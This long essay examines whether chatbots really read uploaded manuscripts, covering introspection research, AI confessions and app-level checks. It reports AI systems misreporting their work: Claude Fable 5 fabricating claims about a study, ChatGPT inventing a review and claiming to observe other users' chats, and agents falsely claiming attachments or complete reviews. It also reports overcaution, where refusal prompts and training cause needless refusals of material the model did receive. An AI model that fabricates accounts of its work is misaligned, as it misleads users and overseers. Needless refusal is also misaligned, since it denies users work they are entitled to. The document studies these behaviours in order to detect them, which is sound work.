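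Researchers have asked whether a model knows anything about its internal states beyond what it could infer from the text. Philosophers call such knowledge privileged access. A person can tell that she is hungry without watching herself walk to the fridge, while an observer has to rely on outward signs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example of how easily a model can seem to have this access. In one study, a model correctly reported its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later work found that its reports followed the style of its text rather than the actual setting, so anyone reading the text could have made the same guess.

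*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment that rules out this kind of guessing. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when it received a request about a particular word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference roughly represented the word. He then added this difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". The model succeeded only if it reported an injection before its reply mentioned the word, and then identified the word correctly.

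With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never claimed to detect an injection in the 100 trials without one. These results suggest that the ability is real but unreliable, and Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Even in successful trials, the model often added descriptions of how the thought felt, which the experiment could not verify.

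Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to a disputed review. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. Opus 4.1 normally described the word as an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the visible text. The model had not chosen the word in either case, so the test also shows that a model can give a false account of its intentions.

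In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical of such results. They found that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their internal states from changes to their input. A model might therefore detect only that something is odd, without having any particular access to its own states. They also re-examined tests in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers given only the input did equally well.

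*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) offers some support for the other side. It changed the model's internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and found evidence that the changes affected what the model reported. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), a survey, describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

No one in these experiments asked a model why it had invented a review. Opus 4.1 failed four times in five to detect one strong, artificial pattern, which is a much simpler task than explaining a whole reply. Newer models may do better, but a writer has little reason to trust a chatbot's explanation of why it made the claim without other evidence.

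### How much a confession is worth

"I lied to you. I never opened your file, and I wanted to impress you" contains several claims that need different evidence. The tool log can show whether the model opened the file, but no log records whether it wanted to impress anyone.

In its first apology in "When The Oracle Lies", ChatGPT wrote that it had relied "solely on the title", which was one of the explanations the writer had just offered. ChatGPT was right that the review was wrong, but it had probably also used search results about the film, which would make its explanation incorrect.

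A September 2026 audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), contains a more detailed admission. Sánchez tested how well six models found facts in a collection of financial documents and used one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to help prepare the paper. In a session on 3 September, the model gave him accurate tables of results but also made three unsupported claims about the study. It misdescribed what a program did, wrote that the study had no test requiring several linked look-ups, and based an imagined reviewer's criticism on details it had not checked.

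Sánchez noticed inconsistencies, challenged the model and checked the source documents. About fifty minutes after the first false claim, Fable 5 listed all three and wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." It added that it had invented the statements "to sound complete", not misremembered them.

The documents support the first part of this confession by showing that the claims were false. Nobody tested the explanation. It is plausible, and it fits the argument that training rewards work that looks complete, but the model could have produced it from general knowledge about why people make things up. The model also begins the confession by agreeing with Sánchez and promising to "say it correctly", which suggests that he had objected to an earlier version. If so, his objection may have influenced the wording of this one.

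Sánchez reports a single case and keeps the transcript in a restricted file for reviewers. One case cannot show how often models admit to inventing claims or how often those admissions are accurate. Sánchez found no difference in tone between the real results and the invented claims, so a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy.

His main test supports the same conclusion. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a rating were rated 80 or higher. That share fell to about half under a provisional rescoring that accepted more answers as correct. So if a chatbot says it is certain it read chapter three, that adds little support to its original claim.

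Chapman also asked ChatGPT to explain its regret. It replied that it felt none and had used the language of regret because such language repairs trust. This explanation is more modest than a claim of real shame, but it is still generated text. Later in the same conversation, ChatGPT told him that users who give it a name are more receptive to its advice, "based on observed interaction patterns across many conversations". The model can't observe other users' conversations in an ordinary chat, so it was probably claiming research it had not done.

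People also misjudge their own motives. The survey describes experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. It also reports that when researchers planted hints in questions, models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. Even reasoning that a model writes before its answer can therefore omit what influenced the answer.

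### False confessions

Suppose the app gave the chatbot all of *Winter Harbour*, and the chatbot made a fair criticism that the woman disliked. She writes, "You didn't actually read it, did you?" The question is leading, and people often apologize to angry customers, so the chatbot may confess to making up the review even though it based the review on the text.

The results from Nam and colleagues make this plausible, since a user's wrong suggestion greatly reduced the accuracy of all three commercial models. In tests on smaller open-weight models, a model's accuracy without a suggestion was a poor guide to how well it resisted a wrong one. But the suggestion came with the question, whereas the woman challenges an answer she already has. The tests also asked models to solve problems, which may be harder than checking whether a long manuscript is in the context.

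The historical personas that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on in-character replies usually withdrew a false claim when asked "Are you sure?" That is welcome, but if a model withdraws true claims just as readily, a withdrawal doesn't help the writer tell whether the claim was true.

Let $h$ be the probability that the manuscript is missing, given everything the writer knew before she made the accusation. Let $c_1$ be the chance that the model confesses if the manuscript is missing, and $c_0$ the chance that it confesses if it has the text. After a confession, the probability that the manuscript is missing is

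$$P(\text{missing}\mid\text{confession})=\frac{h\,c_1}{h\,c_1+(1-h)\,c_0}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot confesses 90% of the time when the manuscript is missing ($c_1$) and 30% of the time when it arrived ($c_0$). If uploads usually work and the review contained nothing suspicious, the probability $h$ that the manuscript is missing might be 10% before the confession. Only 25% of confessions would then be true. If the review had already put a Leeds solicitor's office beside the sea, $h$ might be 80%, and a confession would raise it to 92%. In that case, most of the writer's reason to believe the confession comes from the mistake about the setting.

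## How false claims of reading can be prevented and detected

A chatbot's admission that it never received a manuscript comes too late for a writer who has already cut a good paragraph on its advice, and the admission may also be false. The app's software can act much earlier because it can check how much of the manuscript went into the context and so determine what the chatbot received.

### Notices from the app

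An app can begin every context with a list of the files it received, including the length of each and the result of text extraction. For the scanned copy of *Winter Harbour*, the notice could read:

> One file was received, "Winter Harbour.pdf" (312 pages). No words were extracted because the pages are scanned and have no text layer, so you have none of this novel. Ask the user for a Word file or for the chapter as pasted text.

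If the novel arrived as a Word file but was too long for the context, it could read:

> You have received one file, "Winter Harbour.docx", which is 94,000 words long. This context contains the first 82,700 words (88%). You do not have the ending, so do not comment on it.

The word counts are essential because, in the mirage experiments, a line giving only the number of attachments made models less likely to point out that an image was missing.

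Claude Code already uses a notice of this kind. According to AI Productivity's *Claude Code Gets Smarter About File Changes It Couldn't Show You*, when someone edits a file during a session and the record of the changes doesn't fit in the context, the software inserts a reminder that the file has changed and that the model should read it again if it needs the current contents.

Anthropic uses a more general instruction in its own chat apps. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German documentation page that reproduces the English prompt, includes the sentence "A prompt implying a file is present doesn't mean one is". Claude is to check for itself, because the user may have forgotten to upload the file. According to Alex Albert of Anthropic, quoted by Willison, the company added an earlier instruction in mid-March 2024 because Claude behaved as if it could open web addresses.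 Claude was to say that it could not and ask the user to paste in the text. ChatGPT could have used the same instruction in its conversation with Guinzburg.

No published figures appear to show how much either line helps. Outsiders can't tell what else the model receives about files. Willison (2026) concludes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic doesn't publish the parts of the prompt for particular features and tools, although he relies partly on the model's own description of its context. A developer who builds a Woolf app on a Claude model writes a separate system prompt and would need to add a similar line.

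The OpenClaw model invented its results even though its context contained an error message, so even a good notice may fail. It is safer for the app to withhold the request from the model, which then can't invent a review. If the app can't extract any text from a file, it can display "We could not read any text in Winter Harbour.pdf" and stop there.

Blocking is harder when the list of files is empty, because the writer may have pasted the chapter into the chat or may only want Mrs Woolf's opinion of semicolons. The app would need a rule, such as blocking any message that mentions an attachment when the writer has supplied fewer than 300 words. This rule would stop some legitimate questions and miss some requests for a review. Letting the writer dismiss the warning would make wrongly stopped questions less of a problem, provided the notice stays in the context.

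The app should also display the share of the novel behind each reply, for example "This reply is based on 88% of your novel." In an app that uses retrieval, the software would count each retrieved passage once, and the figure might be 7%. The software has to calculate the figure itself, because a model's claims are a poor guide to how much it has read. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The display costs almost nothing to build, but a company that sells literary advice may not want to show customers a low figure.

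### Letting the character admit it

If the request does reach the model, the persona's instructions should make an honest answer easy. A developer could allow the model to step out of the role for facts about files and tools:

> You speak as Virginia Woolf. When the user refers to a file, link or text you do not have, stop speaking as Woolf and say exactly what you have received. Then return to the role.

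Or the model could stay in character:

> Comment only on text that appears in this conversation. If the user asks about a manuscript and none of it is here, say so as Woolf would: "No parcel has reached me. Would you attach the pages again?"

No published test appears to compare these instructions on missing manuscripts. The nearest evidence is about whether models admit to being an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested models playing a neurosurgeon. Across fourteen models, the disclosure rate was 23.1% under the original prompt. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 27.8%, while explicit permission to disclose being an AI raised it to 63.8%.

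This suggests that adding "always be honest" to a Woolf prompt would do little, and that the instruction should mention missing files. Even then it would probably often fail, since more than a third of replies still did not disclose. Across all sixteen models, the effect ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5. Disclosure fell to 12.4% when the models were told that the persona was roleplay. However, admitting that a file is missing is less awkward for a neurosurgeon or a novelist than admitting to being a computer program.

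*Disclosure By Design* (2026) offers a useful design for the missing experiment. It compares a simple persona prompt with one that adds "do not break from character under any circumstance", and tests five rewordings of each. The rewordings matter because small details of the prompt can change how a model behaves in a role.

A chatbot that admits in character that it has received no manuscript preserves the illusion. This also agrees with Zhang's finding that models behave best when their context contains only what the character could perceive. But the writer may take the admission as part of the fiction, since "No parcel has reached me" could sound like a joke about the post or a reason to wait a few days. Asking the writer to attach the pages again makes the meaning clearer, and the app can also show a plain notice outside the character's speech.

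### Personas that only quote

Another approach is to stop the persona from composing sentences. In *Chatbots of the dead*, Kurzweil and Story describe "Fredbot", which represents Amy Kurzweil's grandfather Fredric, a musician who died in 1970. In 2018, Amy and her father, Ray, digitised Fredric's letters, lectures and journals, and Ray built a chatbot that answers questions only with sentences Fredric wrote. Kurzweil and Story call this kind of chatbot selective, while a generative one produces new sentences in the person's style.

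A Woolf chatbot that replies only with sentences Woolf wrote could not praise "the grey patience of the water" unless Woolf had written those words. It could still mislead the woman who sent *Winter Harbour*. Woolf's letters to authors may well contain a sentence like "I have read your manuscript". A program that picks the closest match to a request for feedback could return that sentence, which would be Woolf's own but false about *Winter Harbour*.

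A selective persona also can't give useful advice on chapter three, because Woolf wrote nothing about it. Even builders of memorial chatbots tend to move away from strict quotation. The first chatbot based on the late Roman Mazurenko was selective, and later versions were generative. Kurzweil and Story explain that someone may add some generated text to make a conversation flow smoothly.

Some defend role-playing chatbots as participatory theatre, in which the user helps to create an imaginary character. This defence works for an imagined talk with a grandfather, whose invented remarks do little harm if everyone understands the performance. It does not help a novelist who intends to revise her book using comments from a Virginia Woolf chatbot. For her, a developer could provide generated comments on her text and, separately, sourced quotations from Woolf's essays on fiction.

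### Training models to decline

Developers can also train a model to notice that an input is missing, which would help every persona built on it. TIDE, a method from Ahmed and colleagues, does this for images. They took 3,000 questions from ten subject areas, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames, and paired each question with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same area, and a wrong image from a different area. The correct response was to answer the question when the image was the correct one and to refuse in the other three cases.

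Training has two stages. The first adjusts the component that connects images to the language model, so that the correct image scores higher than wrong ones for the same question. The second trains small additions to the language model on all 12,000 examples, by reducing the average of

$$\frac14\left(-\log p(a\mid q,v)-\sum_{u}\log p(d_u\mid q,u)\right).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $v$ the correct image, $a$ the answer, $u$ any of the three unsuitable images, and $d_u$ the appropriate refusal for $u$. The loss is small only if the model answers when it has the right image and declines when it doesn't. Ordinary training includes only the first term.

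Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times from different random starting points. On average, its false descriptions of blank images fell from 73.9% to 0.4%, and those based on images from a different area fell from 23.7% to 3.5%. False descriptions based on wrong images from the same area fell less, from 37.5% to 24.4%. But the model refused more often when it had the correct image, 14.8% of the time instead of 2.6%. In one training run of another model, these needless refusals reached 44.3%.

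The researchers also compared other kinds of training and two prompts, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a separate set of questions:

| Method | False answers without a valid image | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt: abstain if the image doesn't support an answer | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Prompt: first classify whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Training on correct images and general refusals | 77.3% | 0.4% |
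| Training on correct and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Training on all four kinds of example (second stage only) | 6.1% | 22.2% |

The prompts work, but they also make models refuse material they did receive. A literary app that refused 71% of the manuscripts it received would soon lose customers. Training models to refuse questions that could not be answered even from the correct image made the problem worse, so learning to refuse in general does not teach a model to notice that an image is missing.

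The most encouraging result for *Winter Harbour* comes from training on correct and blank images, which eliminated false answers about blank images without causing any needless refusals. But false answers about wrong images from the same area rose from 37.2% to 91.6%. If text behaves similarly, a developer could teach a model to report an empty file with little downside, but the model might then review an old draft with even more confidence. Most of the full method's downside seems to come from teaching the model to recognise the wrong image.

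TIDE also helped when the prompt told the model to answer directly. Under that instruction, the original model's rate of false answers doubled to 89.9%, while a trained model's rose only from 13.9% to 15.6%. The true rates are probably lower, because the automated judge counted more false answers than human reviewers did.

Ahmed and colleagues developed and tested the method on images, and no published work appears to have tried it on missing manuscripts. A text version could pair each request for a review with the right novel, no novel, an earlier draft and an unrelated document. A model trained on nine of the ten image areas also did well on the tenth, which gives some reason to hope the method would carry over to text. However, the model still receives a blank image and can recognise it as blank, whereas an app that silently drops a file may leave nothing in its place.

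Existing training for text gives mixed results. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that post-training generally made models better at declining unanswerable questions, but not when the question lacked necessary context, the category closest to a missing chapter. One stage of post-training, which rewards answers that a program can verify, made models less likely to decline when they should have. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to two reasoning models. The models became better at noticing missing information and at declining, but they still often noticed the gap and answered anyway.

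*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Abstain-R1, a small model trained to say "I don't know" and state what is missing. Abstain-R1 scored 44.9%, below the 49.1% of the model it was built from. The comparison is a little unfair because the test supplied retrieved documents, which Abstain-R1 had trained without. Still, it shows that a habit of declining may transfer poorly to a new setting. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that such habits often don't carry over between subjects and that later fine-tuning can erode them. A company that fine-tunes a careful model on Woolf's letters should therefore test it again afterwards. Training alone is not enough, since OpenAI's models still overclaimed after the company had rewarded them for admitting failure.

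### Checking a reply before the writer gets it

An app can check a finished review before displaying it. The simplest check searches the manuscript for every quotation of, say, five words or more, ignoring differences in line breaks and the shape of quotation marks. This search would have caught the speech that the Creative Writing Coach attributed to Labra.

It would also have flagged the coach's improved version, which was in quotation marks but wasn't meant as a quotation from the novel. So the app needs to separate quoted lines from suggested ones, perhaps by having the model put them in different fields. An exact search will also reject a quotation with one word wrong. The software could then find the closest sentence in the novel and show it to the writer beside the model's version.

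The main limitation is that many false reviews contain no quotations. The *Winter Harbour* review would pass because it doesn't quote a line. A developer could require every comment to include a quotation of at least eight words, and have the software delete any comment whose quotation is not in the manuscript. This would make reviews longer and clumsier, and an accurate quotation doesn't guarantee a sensible comment.

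Claims of reading need a different check, against the log of tool calls and inserted text. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes an example from a simulated office. An agent wrote a welcome email to a new employee and stated that the staff handbook was attached. Its tool call contained no attachment, and two steps earlier it had noted that it could not read the file and so would not be able to attach it. Nobody could have detected the false statement from the email's wording, but it was obvious from the log.

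For a novel, software could identify the sentences that appear in only one chapter and count how many of them entered the context. OverclaimBench counted a file as touched if even one unique line had been read, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had covered less than half of the lines. An app should therefore report how much of each chapter entered the context, not just whether any did. If the persona claims to have read thirty chapters and the log contains text from four, the app can withhold the reply or print the correct figure beneath it.

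Recognising the claim is the harder part, because a reply such as "I have lived with your book all week" implies reading without stating it. A second model can compare the reply with the figures from the log, but this requires another model call for each review. The log shows only that the text was available to the model, not that the model used it.

### Tests a writer can run

Few apps show their logs to users, so a writer has to test the chatbot by questioning it. She can ask for the last sentence of chapter three, for example, and compare the answer with her file. The sentence should be hard to guess, even from what she has already written in the chat.

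Suppose a model with the chapter passes this test 95% of the time, and a model without it 2% of the time. These figures are invented, but they are reasonable for a distinctive sentence. If the writer thinks it equally likely that the chapter did or did not arrive, a pass changes the probability that it arrived to

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.02}\approx 98\%.$$

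After a failure, the probability that the manuscript arrived is about 5%. If she already had good reason to be suspicious and put that probability at only 10% before the test, a pass would raise it to 84%, and a second question would be worthwhile.

In a parallel case measured in OverclaimBench, agents reported 83.2% of planted defects when they had all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they did not. If both situations are equally likely beforehand, a reported defect makes it about 98% likely that the agent had the lines. A missed defect is weaker evidence that it didn't, because there is still about a 15% chance that the agent had them and overlooked the problem.

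Her second test is to ask about someone who does not exist, such as "What did you make of Mr Pettifer's speech at the funeral?" If the chatbot praises the speech, something is wrong. But models often accept false premises, so one that has the novel might also praise the speech, while a cautious model without it might reply that it recalls no Mr Pettifer. If 75% of models with the text and 30% of models without it object to the question, an objection raises the probability that a model has the text from 50% to only about 71%. This test is better at exposing an invented review than at confirming a real one.

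A model may refuse to quote a manuscript it has received, so a refusal does not prove that it lacks the text. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 forbids the model to reproduce passages from books, "including the last lines". The rule seems to be aimed at published work, but a model could apply it to an unpublished novel. The writer can instead ask what happens in the last paragraph, since the same prompt allows the model to describe a work.

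A pass proves only that the tested passage was available for that answer. If the app inserted the first 88% of *Winter Harbour*, a question about chapter three would not reveal that the rest was missing. Five questions about random places in the book would miss the gap about 53% of the time ($0.88^5$), but one question about the final page would find it. She should test the passages that matter most to the review she wants.

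In an app that uses retrieval, even a perfect score can mislead her. Each question may trigger its own search and retrieve only the passage that answers it, so the model could answer all five correctly with only a small part of the novel in its context. Its opinion of the pacing would still be based on scattered pages. The model can also fail when the whole book is in the index, because a search for "the last sentence of chapter three" may return the wrong passage. And a model that passes may not have the novel days later, because the app may have removed it to make room for the conversation.

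For a more thorough test, she can borrow the unique markers that Li used to study text extractors. In a copy of the manuscript, she adds an odd sentence to the opening, the middle and the final chapter, such as "The brass heron weighed eleven ounces." She uploads the copy and asks the chatbot to list any sentences that don't belong, without describing them. A narrow search is less likely to find them because the question contains none of their words. If the chatbot finds only the first one, the model may not have received the rest of the book, or it may have overlooked the others. She should send her agent the clean copy.
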